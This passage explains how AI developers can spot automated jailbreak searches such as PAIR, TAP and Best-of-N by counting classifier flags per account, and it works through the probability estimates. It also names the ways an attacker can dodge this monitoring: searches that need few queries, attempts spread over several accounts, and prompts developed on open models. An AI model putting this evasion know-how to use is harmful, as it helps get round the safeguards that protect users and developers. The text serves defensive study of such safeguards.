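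A search can be easy to spot even when each prompt looks fairly innocent. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of ordinary requests at random. An ordinary account that sends 100 requests then has about a one in 50,000 chance of getting three or more flags. If the classifier flags half the prompts in a 90-query PAIR search, the attacker's account gets about 45 flags. The developer could review or suspend the account long before the search finishes.

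Real flags aren't random, though. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly blocked chemistry questions more often than other requests, so a chemist could collect several flags through legitimate work. A developer could reduce these mistakes by also checking whether the flagged prompts resemble one another, for example with the embeddings that ToxSearch-S uses to sort prompts into species. PAIR's rewrites may have few words in common, but unless they drift off topic, they are all attempts to get the same information.

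This kind of monitoring works best alongside a strong classifier. Suppose that each attempt has an independent probability p of getting through, that every failure triggers a flag, and that the developer suspends an account at its tenth flag. The attacker's chance of at least one success before suspension is

> 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If each attempt independently has probability p of getting past a classifier, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65% when p is 10%, but only 1% when p is 0.1%. A classifier that blocks more attempts therefore gives the developer more time to notice the search. Attackers can get more attempts by using several accounts, so the developer also needs ways to link accounts or limit access. Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

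Some methods are much easier to detect this way than others. Best-of-N can send thousands of versions of the same request, while TAP, or GPTFuzzer with good seeds, often needs fewer than 30 queries. If an attacker develops the prompt on an open model, the protected system receives almost no series of related queries to detect. But the open model gives no information about a company's private classifiers, so an attacker who needs to learn how they respond still has to query the protected system.
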